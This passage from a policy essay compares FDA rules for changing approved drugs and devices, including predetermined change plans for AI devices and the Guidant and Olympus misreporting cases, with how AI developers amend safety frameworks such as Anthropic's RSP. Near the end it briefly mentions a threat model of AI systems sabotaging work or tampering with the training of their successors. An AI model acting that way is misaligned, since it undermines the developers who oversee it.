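| 30-day notice | New manufacturing method that affects safety or effectiveness | 30 days after FDA receives the notice, unless FDA finds it inadequate |
| Periodic report | Change that does not affect safety or effectiveness | Immediately |

The type of full supplement depends on the change. A panel-track supplement covers a major change, such as a new use, that needs substantial clinical data. A 180-day supplement covers other significant changes, for example in design or software. According to FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*, a real-time supplement covers a minor change that the company and the agency have agreed to review together in a meeting or similar forum. On an older page about this process, FDA promised to fax its decision within five working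 days of the meeting.

The special supplement resembles a CBE-0. It covers certain changes in labeling, quality control and manufacturing that make the device or its use safer. The company can make the change once FDA acknowledges the filing, before the agency approves it. FDA allows companies to add quality specifications and test methods this way, but not to replace approved ones. They also can't use it to change a device's design, software or energy source, so even a safer design has to wait for approval.

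FDA reviews manufacturing changes to devices less strictly than design changes. Even if a new manufacturing method affects safety or effectiveness, the company can start with a 30-day notice. According to FDA, if it finds the notice inadequate, it tells the company to submit a 135-day supplement instead. For drugs, by contrast, a major manufacturing change needs a prior approval supplement (PAS).

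FDA would learn of the changes in the alarm example sooner if the monitor had a PMA. The company would need a supplement for any added second that affected safety or effectiveness, whether or not the effect was significant. If an added second had no such effect, the company could make the change immediately but would have to include it in its next periodic report.

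## Changes approved in advance by protocol

Companies usually file with FDA when they are ready to make a change or have already made it. A company that can foresee a change may instead ask FDA to review it months or years earlier. It submits a change protocol, which states the planned change, how the company will test it, and which test results will allow it to go ahead. If FDA approves the protocol and the results meet its criteria, a drug company can make the change with a lighter filing, and a device company may not have to file anything.

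### Protocols under the drug rule

Paragraph (e) of section 314.70 lets a drug company submit a protocol for specified types of manufacturing change. According to the eCFR, the protocol describes the tests and studies the company will run to show that the change does not harm the drug, and the acceptance criteria (the results that count as a pass). Paragraph (e) does not cover labeling, so a company cannot use it to get advance approval to remove a warning.

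If the protocol was not part of the original application, FDA must approve a supplement before the company sells any drug made with the change. Approval "may subsequently justify a reduced reporting category", so the lighter filing is not automatic. FDA reasons that using the protocol reduces the potential risk of an adverse effect. The company is less likely to miss a problem if FDA has already checked how it will look for one, although the new machine or factory is itself no safer.

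The regulation's list of minor changes also relies on protocols. A company can change the packaging of a nonsterile drug within the approved type and disclose the change in its annual report if it shows, under an approved protocol, that the new packaging is equivalent to the old.

### The two steps in Q12

Q12 sets out a fuller procedure, called a post-approval change management protocol. In the version published by EMA, it has two steps.

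First, the company sends the regulator a written protocol that sets out the proposed change, the reasons for it, an assessment of the risks, and the planned tests with their acceptance criteria. The company also proposes the reporting category to use later. It can submit the protocol with its original application or at any time afterwards, even if it has not agreed a list of established conditions. The regulator must approve the protocol before the company carries it out.

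Second, the company runs the tests. If the results meet the criteria and any other conditions hold, the company submits the results in the agreed category. That category may still require the company to wait for approval, since some protocols only shorten the review. If a result misses its criterion, the company can still apply to make the change, but only in the ordinary category.

FDA's Q12 annexes give the example of a company that wants a second factory to make a tablet's active ingredient. Three consecutive batches from the new factory must meet the approved specification. Because the batches must be consecutive, the company cannot make five and submit the best three. The new factory also needs an acceptable inspection record and similar equipment, and the company may not change the chemical route, the impurities or the test methods at the same time.

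The company must start stability studies immediately, but it can report the results after it begins using the factory. In a related example, FDA notes that stability studies traditionally determine how long a move between factories takes. Much of the time saved therefore probably comes from agreeing in advance which evidence the company can submit later.

The related example covers several biotechnology products moving among several factories. For each move, the company compares the new material with statistical ranges drawn from the product's entire manufacturing history. It also assesses the receiving factory, and the outcome determines what the company must submit and whether FDA may need to inspect. The protocol allows adjustments for differences in scale and equipment, but excludes "opportunistic" process changes, such as one intended to increase yield. Otherwise the company could use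 a routine move to make an unrelated change that FDA had not considered.

Q12 allows a protocol to cover many products only if the risk is similar across them and the same precautions work for all of them. A company can also reuse a protocol for the same type of change throughout a product's life. If a protocol covers several changes to one product, the company must explain how the changes are related and address their cumulative effect.

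### When the lighter category is not available

A change made under a Q12 protocol must not add any risk to patient safety, product quality or efficacy. Q12 also excludes changes that would need new data on safety or efficacy, or studies of how the human body absorbs and processes the drug. This rules out some changes to a drug's formula, and any process change that creates an impurity whose toxicity the company must study. The exclusion is sensible because a regulator can set a limit on an impurity before anyone measures it, but a clinical trial may reveal an unexpected side effect that someone has to weigh against the drug's benefits.

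The company may also need to make a change that the protocol did not mention. If the change is significant, such as reversing the order of two manufacturing steps, the company must file it under the ordinary rules. It can usually make minor adjustments under the protocol if it can justify them and they do not alter the protocol's technical principles.

An agreed category can also stop applying. Before making the change, the company must review its original risk assessment using anything it has learned since. If the risk has increased, the company must return to the ordinary category or consult the regulator. Suppose the tablet maker discovers, after FDA approves its protocol, that the active ingredient breaks down in humid air and that the second factory is much more humid than the first. It could no longer rely on the agreed category, even if all three batches passed.

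The company does this review itself, and an honest answer may delay it by months. FDA's example offers some protection by requiring the company to confirm in its second submission that the risk assessment has not changed, or to supply an updated one. A company that hid the humidity problem would have to make a false statement to the regulator.

Q12 and the American regulation differ on how a company may amend an approved protocol. Under Q12, a company that replaces a test with one at least as good at detecting harm normally only has to notify the regulator. A more significant change to the protocol may need approval or a new protocol. Section 314.70(e) requires an approved supplement for any change to a protocol before the company distributes the affected drug, so on a literal reading a company would have to wait even if it only wanted to add a more sensitive test.

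### Change plans for devices

FDA proposed a similar arrangement for devices in a 2019 discussion paper on AI software. Software that learns from data can improve each time its maker retrains it, but under the ordinary 510(k) test each significant improvement may need a new submission. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a company make a change without a new 510(k) or PMA supplement if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that FDA has approved or cleared.

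The section covers more than AI. Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* reported that the August 2024 draft guidance for medical devices in general covered changes such as new packaging, materials and sterilization methods. FDA does not appear to have finalized that draft. It issued final guidance for AI in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 18, 2025, according to the National Law Review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the three-part structure that the 2024 edition explains in detail.

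In the first part, the description of modifications, FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, such as retraining a model to raise its accuracy or making it work with new cameras. The company has to say how often it expects to update the device, whether every device will get the same update, and whether software will install updates without human review. FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests that companies set boundaries on them.

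The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The company must keep test data separate from training data, and should generally collect the two at different sites. It must also set its acceptance criteria in advance. If a modified version fails and the company can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and not implement the modification. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

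The third part is the impact assessment, in which the company weighs the benefits and risks of each modification, including the risk that the device will work worse for some groups of patients. The company compares the unmodified device with a version that includes only that modification, then describes the combined effect of all the modifications.

A plan must keep the device within its intended use, and FDA generally wants the device to stay within its indications. The company can submit a plan only in a filing on which FDA makes an affirmative decision, so it cannot use a notice that takes effect unless FDA objects. If FDA and the company cannot agree on the plan, the company can withdraw it, and FDA may then authorize the device without it.

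PCCPs give companies more freedom than drug protocols do. A drug company still sends its results to the regulator in the agreed reporting category. If a device company follows its plan, it records the update in its own files, much as it would with a letter to file. FDA recommends that the next submission for the device summarize the updates, but it does not intend to review their adequacy again. The plan therefore moves a change from the prior-approval tier to the class that companies record without reporting.

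Users may learn of an update before FDA does. FDA recommends that the labeling mention the plan and describe each update that affects use, including the device's current performance and the data behind the change. It also recommends that the device's public summary list the planned changes and the performance requirements, except for trade secrets, so a hospital can see in advance what the company is allowed to change.

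If a company departs from its plan, the device is generally adulterated and misbranded under federal law, and FDA may seek a seizure or an injunction. The company can skip a planned change, or file an ordinary submission for it, without violating the plan.

A company will generally need a new submission to amend the plan itself, because FDA expects most amendments to significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA recommends including a version with tracked changes, and it focuses its review on the parts that have changed most. A special 510(k) may be enough if established methods exist to evaluate the amendment.

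### A retrained diagnostic model

A hypothetical program flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads them first. FDA has cleared it with a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning it flags 90 of every 100 collapsed lungs. Its specificity is 85 percent, so it wrongly flags 15 of every 100 X-rays that show no collapsed lung. The company wants to retrain it on more images to reduce false alarms.

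The company's plan, which FDA cleared with the device, sets three limits for an update:

1. Specificity must be significantly higher than the original device's.
2. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in sensitivity must stay above –2 percentage points, compared with both the original device and the version now in use.
3. Measured sensitivity must not fall by more than 3 points for either men or women.

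The company tests each version on the same 1,000 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 2,000 without one, none of which it uses for training. The X-rays with a collapsed lung are split equally between men and women.

| Version | Specificity | Sensitivity | Change from original (95% interval) | Change from previous version (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0% | 90.0% | – | – | Cleared |
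| Update 1 | 88.0% | 89.7% | –0.3 (–1.9 to +1.3) | –0.3 (–1.9 to +1.3) | Release |
| Update 2 | 89.5% | 89.0% | –1.0 (–2.8 to +0.8) | –0.7 (–1.9 to +0.5) | Do not release |

The first update finds 30 collapsed lungs that the original missed but misses 33 that the original found, so sensitivity falls by 3 in 1,000, or 0.3 points. The two versions disagree on 63 X-rays, which makes the standard error about √63 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so its lower end is –1.9 points. Sensitivity falls by 1 point for women and rises by 0.4 points for men. Specificity has clearly improved. Given these results, the company can release the update without a new 510(k).

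The second update has even fewer false alarms, and its measured sensitivity is only 1 point below the original's. But the company cannot rule out a true loss of more than 2 points, so the update fails. It would have passed if the company had compared it only with update 1. FDA recommends both comparisons, which guard against gradual drift like that in the monitor example.

Now suppose the plan requires three radiologists to decide which X-rays really show a collapsed lung, but the company can find only two for a later update. Even if the model meets every numerical limit, the company has not followed the protocol. In a similar FDA example about ventilator software, the company had to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan, and FDA concluded that the company needed a new submission.

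At least one company has updated a diagnostic model this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The company also made sure that no patient's data appeared in more than one dataset and checked that the update was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients.

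### How many devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 such devices authorized in 2024, about 17 percent, had a PCCP. Radiology accounted for 15 of the plans, neurology for 4 and anesthesiology for 3. American manufacturers submitted 17, and companies in eight other countries submitted the rest. FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024, so these companies had to prepare their plans using the 2023 draft or their own discussions with the agency.

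There seems to be no comparable count for 2025 or 2026. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that FDA had authorized more than 1,247 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, but that total includes devices with and without plans. Little published research seems to cover what the plans contain. The number of plans does not measure how much freedom they give companies, how often companies use them, or how many updates fail their tests.

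### Changes that nobody foresaw

A change protocol is useful only if the company can predict what it will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a European proposal to introduce PCCPs, argues that companies often can't do this for innovative AI devices. FDA's examples support this. In one, a company retrains software that detects when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable, and finds that the new model predicts instability before it begins. This could be more valuable than the planned improvement, but the company needs a new submission before it can claim this ability, because its plan contains no method for testing predictions.

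A plan can describe a type of change without naming every instance. In an example from FDA, the plan for software that analyzes photographs of skin lesions allows the company to add any smartphone or tablet whose camera meets a minimum specification, as long as the software still performs well enough. That could include a phone that did not exist when FDA authorized the plan. The plan does not cover a thermal camera or a version for patients to use by themselves, which would raise questions FDA has not considered.

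A plan that covered any improvement would leave the company to decide what counted as an improvement. The EU's AI Act has a similar unresolved problem. It requires no new conformity assessment for changes that the provider defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

The other weakness of a protocol is that it depends on measurable criteria. Sensitivity is easy to measure on stored X-rays, but those tests do not show whether radiologists will trust the new version too much or treat patients sooner. FDA tells companies to consider whether database testing is enough or users need to try the device. If nobody can name a result that would show a change to be safe, the company has little to put in a protocol, and ordinary review is the better choice. An AI developer seeking advance approval to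 replace a safeguard would likewise have to specify the test the new one must pass.

Even a precise criterion can be too lenient. The 2-point limit in the X-ray example would allow up to 200 additional missed cases among 10,000 patients with collapsed lungs. Whether fewer false alarms justify that risk is a medical judgment, not a statistical one. A protocol helps because FDA and the company make that judgment before either knows how the new model performed. Once the results are in, a company with a product ready to sell has a reason to argue that a narrow failure does not matter.

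## Delay, workload and wrong classifications

A company without an approved protocol has to use the ordinary filings, so its wait depends on FDA's reviewers. It also chooses the filing category itself, and a wrong choice can go unnoticed for years. FDA publishes its review times every year, but wrong classifications are much harder to count, and the best evidence about them comes from court cases.

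### How long drug changes take

FDA agrees on review goals with industry in return for user fees. For brand-name drugs and most biologics, it aims to act on 90 percent of prior approval supplements for manufacturing changes within four months. For manufacturing supplements that do not need prior approval, it allows itself six months. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* gives the number of supplements received in each fiscal year, which runs from October to September:

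| Fiscal year | Prior approval required | Prior approval not required | Share requiring prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,168 | 1,717 | 40% |
| 2021 | 1,243 | 1,779 | 41% |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 1,518 | 43% |
| 2023 | 1,275 | 1,738 | 42% |
| 2024 | 1,411 | 1,796 | 44% |
| 2025 | 1,667 | 1,787 | 48% |

Nearly all the growth since 2020 has been in the strictest category. The counts don't show whether companies are making riskier changes or classifying the same changes more cautiously.

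FDA met both goals for supplements it received in fiscal 2024, acting on time on 97 percent of those needing prior approval and 98 percent of the rest. An action can be an approval, a letter listing what is wrong with the filing, or the company's withdrawal of the filing. The percentages therefore measure only how promptly FDA acted, and some companies would have had to file again.

FDA gives itself more time to review the lighter filings because those companies are not waiting for its answer. This largely avoids the delays to more urgent filings that FDA feared in 1985. The disadvantage is that a company can ship a changed product about five months before FDA's target date for finishing the review under a CBE-30, or six months before it under a CBE-0.

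Supplements for new uses take longest. FDA's goal is to review them within ten months, or six if it gives them priority. The user-fee goals do not cover other labeling supplements or annual reports, so the published figures do not measure how quickly FDA reads the filings in the report-later tier.

Generic drug companies appear to use the lighter filings much more. Lachman Consultants' *Update of Generic Drugs Program Monthly and Quarterly Activities Report* (2025) reports FDA figures of 1,128 changes-being-effected supplements and 189 prior approval supplements for August 2025. Lachman Consultants' *Full FY 2025 OGD Statistical Report Issues* (2025) gives 787 and 145 for September. Over the two months, 85 percent of supplements were in the lighter categories. But these totals don't separate manufacturing changes from labeling changes, and generic companies usually file a CBE-0 when they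 copy a new warning from the brand's label, which could explain much of the difference.

### How long device changes take

For devices, FDA aims to decide on a 180-day supplement within 180 days and a real-time supplement within 90, not counting time the company spends answering questions. The goal for panel-track supplements is 285 calendar days. MedTech Dive reported in July 2026 that a draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 would keep that goal and lower the 510(k) goal from 128 to 112 days over the five years, much as the current agreement does.

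Companies may wait longer in practice. The investment bank BTIG calculated that 510(k) clearances in the first half of 2026 took about 156 days on average, roughly a week longer than before. This average isn't directly comparable with FDA's goal, because BTIG grouped devices by when they were cleared, while FDA generally tracks its goals by the year it received the filing.

*US FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report*, by the consultancy Emergo by UL, lists 3,238 510(k)s, 41 original PMAs and 2,210 PMA supplements authorized in 2025, based on a search of FDA's databases. PMAs cover the highest-risk devices, so FDA authorized about 54 changes to these devices for every new one. The counts exclude filings that FDA turned down, and the 510(k) total combines new devices with modified ones.

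### When waiting makes patients less safe

A review protects patients from a bad change but keeps them on the old product in the meantime. Suppose a fault in an implant injures six people a year, and the company has a repair ready. A four-month review would allow about two more injuries. Now suppose one repair in 50 has a hidden flaw that would injure 200 people before anyone noticed it, and reviewers would catch half of these flaws. On average, review would prevent 200 × 1/50 × 1/2 = 2 injuries, about as many as the delay allows. If the fault were more dangerous, or the repair were simpler and so less likely to have a hidden flaw, patients would be better off without the wait.

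Nobody has reliable numbers like these when a company files. The reporting categories are a rough substitute, and they can be badly wrong for a particular change.

Delay also affects which improvements companies attempt. A more sensitive test or a newer machine may save a company little money, so the company may not adopt it if that means preparing a supplement and waiting months for an answer. A company may also hold back a finished improvement to file it together with others.

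The problem grows when a company sells in many countries. Suppose one regulator approves a new process in 4 months, another in 12 and a third in 24. The company can run both the old and new processes for 20 months, which costs money and risks shipping a country the wrong version. Or it can keep the old process everywhere until the slowest regulator agrees, but then patients in the first country wait 24 months for a change their regulator approved in 4. Shared guidelines such as Q12 should narrow these gaps, but few countries have fully adopted Q12.

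Drug companies often estimate that it takes several years to get every regulator to approve a single change. The estimate is plausible because regulators' rules differ widely, but it comes from companies that want fewer reviews and can choose their longest-delayed changes as examples. It would be difficult to check independently, because abandoned improvements leave no filings to count.

While a company waits for approval to fix a serious fault, it can stop selling the old version and warn doctors about the units already in use. If it does neither, the review delay is only part of the reason patients remain at risk.

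### How FDA finds out about a wrong choice

FDA can easily catch a misclassified change if the company describes it honestly in a supplement, because a reviewer will read the supplement. If the company uses an annual report or a letter to file, FDA depends on someone noticing the error later.

Sometimes an inspection uncovers a wrong classification. In March 2025, FDA sent a warning letter to Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors for people with diabetes. After inspecting the company's plants, FDA concluded that Dexcom should have filed a new 510(k) before changing a component of the sensors. Sensors with the new component were less accurate, which is dangerous for people who use the readings to set their insulin doses. The letter is one of the clearer recent examples of FDA overruling a company's decision not to file, but a single letter can't show how common such mistakes are.

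Employees can reveal changes that inspectors miss. Endovascular Technologies, a subsidiary of the device maker Guidant, sold a system for repairing weakened arteries. Its sales representatives told surgeons about a technique that involved breaking the handle off the device. The technique was not in the instructions, and the company had not asked FDA to approve it. After a patient died, a group of employees concluded that FDA needed to know, but the company still did not report it. FDA learned of the problems from an anonymous letter by employees, and the company pleaded guilty in the summer of 2003. That same summer, another part of Guidant sent FDA a misleading report about a different device.

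### Guidant's repaired defibrillator

In August 2000, FDA approved Guidant's Ventak Prizm 2 DR, an implantable defibrillator that detects a dangerous heart rhythm and shocks the heart back to normal. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2010) sets out what Guidant later admitted. In 2002 the company discovered that electricity could arc inside the Prizm and short-circuit it, preventing it from delivering a lifesaving shock. Guidant changed the device that April and again on November 13, when it began covering a tube in the pulse generator with an insulated sleeve.

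The repair affected the device's safety, so Guidant needed FDA to approve a PMA supplement before using it. Instead, Guidant listed the November change as a minor alteration in an annual report on August 19, 2003, writing that "device performance is unaffected by this change".

Guidant also kept selling devices made before April 2002 after it had started making improved ones, as it admitted in a statement quoted by HealthDay. The company said that the data at the time showed no unusual failure rate and that it had believed the device was reliable.

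In March 2005, 21-year-old Joshua Oukrup died while cycling when his Prizm defibrillator short-circuited, according to American Medical News (2005). His doctors, Barry Maron and Robert Hauser, learned that Guidant had known about the fault, and they made it public. Guidant then wrote to physicians and acknowledged 26 failures, including one recent death, according to FDAnews' *Guidant Notifies Physicians Regarding Implantable Defibrillator*. About 24,000 of the devices were in patients worldwide.

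By then FDA had some of the evidence. Meier (2005) reported in the New York Times that Guidant's February 2005 annual report showed the Prizm short-circuiting about once a month. FDA treated such reports as confidential. Its policy was to review them within 90 days, but it was unclear when anyone had read this one or what they had concluded from it.

Guidant had a similar problem with another defibrillator, the Contak Renewal. In July 2004, a doctor in Spain saw a warning on the screen while testing a patient's Renewal. The warning indicated a problem with the leads, the wires that run to the heart. The doctor tested them, found nothing wrong and sent the patient home. About a week later, the patient had a cardiac event and died when the device failed to respond.

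Guidant stopped shipping the Renewal that August but kept marketing devices that had already left the factory. In March 2005 it sent doctors new instructions for handling the warning, without mentioning the short-circuit fault or the death. Because the instructions were meant to reduce a health risk, Guidant had to report them to FDA within ten working days. It failed to do so, and it did not officially inform FDA and the public about the short circuits in both models until June 17. Three patients had died by then, according to the Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*.

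FDA classified Guidant's June safety notices as recalls of the most serious kind. It inspected the company's cardiac unit that August and later warned Guidant that some manufacturing and record-keeping problems remained (Los Angeles Times, *Guidant Problems Remain, FDA Says*). The inspection came too late to uncover the original fault.

Prosecutors charged Guidant on February 25, 2010, with making a false report about the Prizm and failing to report the Renewal correction. Guidant pleaded guilty in April, but Judge Donovan Frank rejected the plea agreement, partly because it included no probation. Boston Scientific had bought Guidant in 2006, and prosecutors argued that probation would be meaningless for a subsidiary that no longer operated. Frank answered that a company should not escape probation by changing its corporate form. On January 12, 2011, he sentenced Guidant to about $296 million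 in fines and forfeiture and three years' probation, with quarterly reports and unannounced inspections of its records. When the same sum was part of the plea agreement, FDA's commissioner called it the largest criminal penalty ever imposed on a device maker under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, according to the Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty for Not Reporting Defibrillator Safety Problems*.

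Frank also found no evidence that the false report itself had harmed anyone. The November repair made the Prizm safer, and nobody had reported an arcing failure in a device made after the repair. He was deciding who could claim compensation for the specific crimes in the case, so he did not consider what FDA might have done with an honest filing.

An honest supplement in 2002 would have had to explain why the device needed a new sleeve. FDA could then have asked about the old devices in hospital storerooms and in patients' chests. A filing for a change intended to make a device safer also reveals a danger in the version already in use, which is a better reason to review such changes than the risk of new faults. Similarly, when an AI developer adds a safeguard, outsiders may want to know what problem prompted it, even if the safeguard needs no approval.

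FDA might still have been slow to act, as its handling of the February 2005 report suggests. But doctors would have had a better chance of hearing about the fault before Oukrup died.

Misclassification can also be expensive for a company that reports it promptly. On March 15, 2010, three weeks before the guilty plea, Boston Scientific stopped shipping all its implantable defibrillators and began retrieving unsold ones because it had not submitted some manufacturing changes for approval. FDA cleared two changes, and shipments resumed a month later.

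### The duodenoscope redesign

Doctors pass a duodenoscope, a flexible tube with a camera, through the mouth to treat blocked bile ducts and other digestive problems. Hospitals clean each scope and reuse it on other patients. Older models had an open channel near the tip. Olympus closed the channel in a new model, the TJF-Q180V, which it began selling in 2010 without filing a new 510(k). RAPS reported that Fujifilm, another manufacturer, also switched from an open to a closed channel without a new 510(k).

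The redesign was dangerous because bacteria could survive in the closed-channel scopes even after staff followed the cleaning instructions. In early 2012, about 22 patients at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands contracted infections connected to the scope. That summer, an independent expert at Delft University of Technology reported to Olympus that the tip had cracks and crevices that could harbor bacteria and were very hard to clean, and recommended an immediate investigation of all such scopes. According to the Justice Department's *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive Plead Guilty to Distributing Endoscopes*, Olympus did not send FDA the required follow-up report on the Dutch infections or either of the required reports on two French outbreaks, which infected eight more patients.

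American hospitals did little better. Senator Patty Murray's staff linked closed-channel duodenoscopes to at least 25 outbreaks that sickened at least 250 patients worldwide between 2012 and spring 2015, and traced 19 of the outbreaks to Olympus scopes. At least 16 of the hospitals were in the United States, and apparently none of these had properly filed the federal report required after a device injures a patient, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospitals failed to report outbreaks linked to tainted scopes, Senate report says* (2016). The true number of outbreaks may be higher, since a later statement from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *FDA Document Suggests Higher Number of Duodenoscope Incidents Than Previously Reported* (2016), cited another FDA document.

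Even the reports that reached the FDA could be misleading. Some hospitals eventually told the manufacturer, but manufacturers may rewrite injury reports before sending them to the FDA's database. Senate investigators found that some of Olympus's reports understated the number of infected patients, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why it took years for the FDA to warn about infections* (2016). Hospitals and manufacturers both had reason to say little, because a report could lead to a lawsuit.

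MD+DI reported that FDA took nearly 18 months after learning of the infections to issue a safety warning. The warning came on February 19, 2015, after the Los Angeles Times described an outbreak at a UCLA hospital that infected seven patients, three of whom died. By then the scopes had infected at least 195 patients in the United States. FDA also disclosed in early 2015 that the Olympus scope had reached the market without clearance.

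Olympus pleaded guilty on December 10, 2018, to three counts of distributing misbranded devices. The judge fined it $80 million and ordered it to forfeit $5 million. A former senior executive, Hisao Yabe, pleaded guilty to one count. The charges concerned the missing injury reports, not the missing 510(k), so the case did not establish a penalty for choosing the wrong category. But Olympus agreed to audit whether its endoscopes for use in sterile parts of the body had reached the US market by the correct route.

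The $85 million was more than two and a half times the roughly $33 million in gross profit that Olympus made on misbranded scopes between August 2012 and October 2014. Even so, a company facing the same figures would come out ahead on average if it expected a less than 39 percent chance of being caught and convicted (33 ÷ 85). This calculation overstates the temptation, because it leaves out lawsuits and lost reputation and assumes that Olympus would have lost every sale by reporting honestly. It still suggests that a large fine does not deter much if detection is unlikely.

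It isn't clear that a timely 510(k) would have prevented the outbreaks. Only Olympus and Fujifilm had skipped clearance, but the Senate investigators concluded that none of the manufacturers had adequately tested whether hospitals could clean the scopes. The investigators also wanted FDA to have stronger authority to reject a 510(k) with poor cleaning data, so a reviewer might have seen the problem and still cleared the scope. Healio's *Senate Report Pins ERCP Scope-Related 'Superbug' Outbreaks on FDA, Manufacturers, Hospitals* (2016) quotes a response from Olympus, which said the Senate report showed a shared responsibility.

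A filing would at least have given FDA a chance to ask for better tests before the first infection. FDA would also have known that the channel had changed, which might have made it easier to connect outbreaks in different hospitals. The investigators also asked FDA to update its guidance on when a modified device needs a new 510(k). At the time, companies were still using the 1997 version because Congress had made FDA withdraw the 2011 draft.

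### What studies of supplements and recalls miss

A 2014 study in *JAMA* by Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim gives a broader view of how well the categories work than individual scandals can. It used FDA's records of pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and related heart devices from 1979 to 2012, and found 77 original PMAs and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements for each original device. More than a third of the supplements changed the device's design. The study also examined 64 of the 180-day supplements that FDA approved between 2010 and 2012, and only 15 of them included new data from patients.

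Many of the heart devices that doctors were implanting had therefore reached the market as modifications of older ones, often without a new clinical trial. Omitting the trial is reasonable for some changes, since laboratory tests can assess a longer-lasting battery better than a small trial can. It is worrying for others, because a device can end up very different from the one originally tested in patients. The study counted approvals, not injuries, so it does not show that devices approved through supplements were less safe.

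It also could not count changes for which companies never filed a supplement. Guidant's November 2002 repair would not appear among the supplements, because Guidant put it in an annual report. A similar study of 510(k)s would have missed the Olympus redesign for as long as Olympus sold the device without one. Wrongly classified changes are therefore the most likely to be missing from the records researchers use to study device changes.

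Matching changes to later recalls would not solve this. Guidant's serious recall in 2005 covered Prizm devices made without the 2002 repair, but a researcher who had somehow learned of the repair might blame it for the recall. Even when a change causes a recall, its category may have been right, because a review can miss a fault that appears only after years of use. Devices with many supplements may also have more recalls because they are popular, have been on sale for longer or receive more attention from doctors.

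It is just as easy to read too much into a low number of recalls. If few recalls followed changes in the lighter categories, companies could be classifying changes well, or nobody could be connecting the injuries to changes they don't know about.

FDA could better estimate how often companies choose too lenient a category by having reviewers classify a random sample of letters to file and annual-report changes without seeing the company's choice. The share that reviewers put in a stricter category than the company had would give an error rate, at least for changes that companies had documented honestly. Reviewers would have caught the Prizm repair only if they had asked for the engineering records, because the annual report described the sleeve as a minor alteration.

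## How AI safety policies are changed now

When a drug or device company wrongly decides not to file a change, outsiders may never learn of it. Changes to AI safety frameworks are easier to track, because developers publish the frameworks and anyone can compare versions. But developers don't need outside consent to change their frameworks, and the main laws on the subject let them publish the new text after the change.

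### What a safety framework contains

A typical framework describes abilities that would make a model dangerous, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards the company will apply if a model reaches one. It also explains how the company will test its models and who decides whether to develop or release them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, is a detailed example. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The first applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, and the second to models that could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop new ones. Another threshold covers heavily used AI systems that could plausibly sabotage important work, for instance by tampering with the training of their successors.

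The last threshold concerns AI that automates research. A company's models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, meaning two years' progress happens in one, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, the combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double speed, it would be 9 × 9 = 81 times.

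The exact wording of a threshold matters because it determines when safeguards apply. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), a secondhand account based on Gizmodo's reporting, Anthropic indicated on November 10, 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it now considered the research threshold crossed. Its planned safeguards at that level include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior. The safeguards for the lower weapons threshold include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), access controls, and protection against theft of the model.

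The RSP mixes binding promises with goals and recommendations, and readers have to separate them, much as a drug reviewer separates established conditions from supportive information. Anthropic lists its own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It declines to follow those recommendations unconditionally, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Some of its promises to delay a model therefore depend on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

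Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report containing its test results and its overall judgment of the danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. They have the final say on whether its risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously.

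### Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the date it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

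The rule allows a change to be published on the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. The RSP also sets no period for outsiders to comment. The rule's timing resembles that of the CBE-0, but no regulator can later disapprove the change.

The changelog is useful but uneven. The entry for version 3.4 describes five changes and gives reasons for most of them. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) also offers redlines, which are copies with the changes marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to a post explaining the changes (Anthropic, 2026). The largest revision is therefore the hardest to check line by line. A redline of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text, but a table matching each old commitment to its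 replacement, or noting that it had none, would solve the problem.

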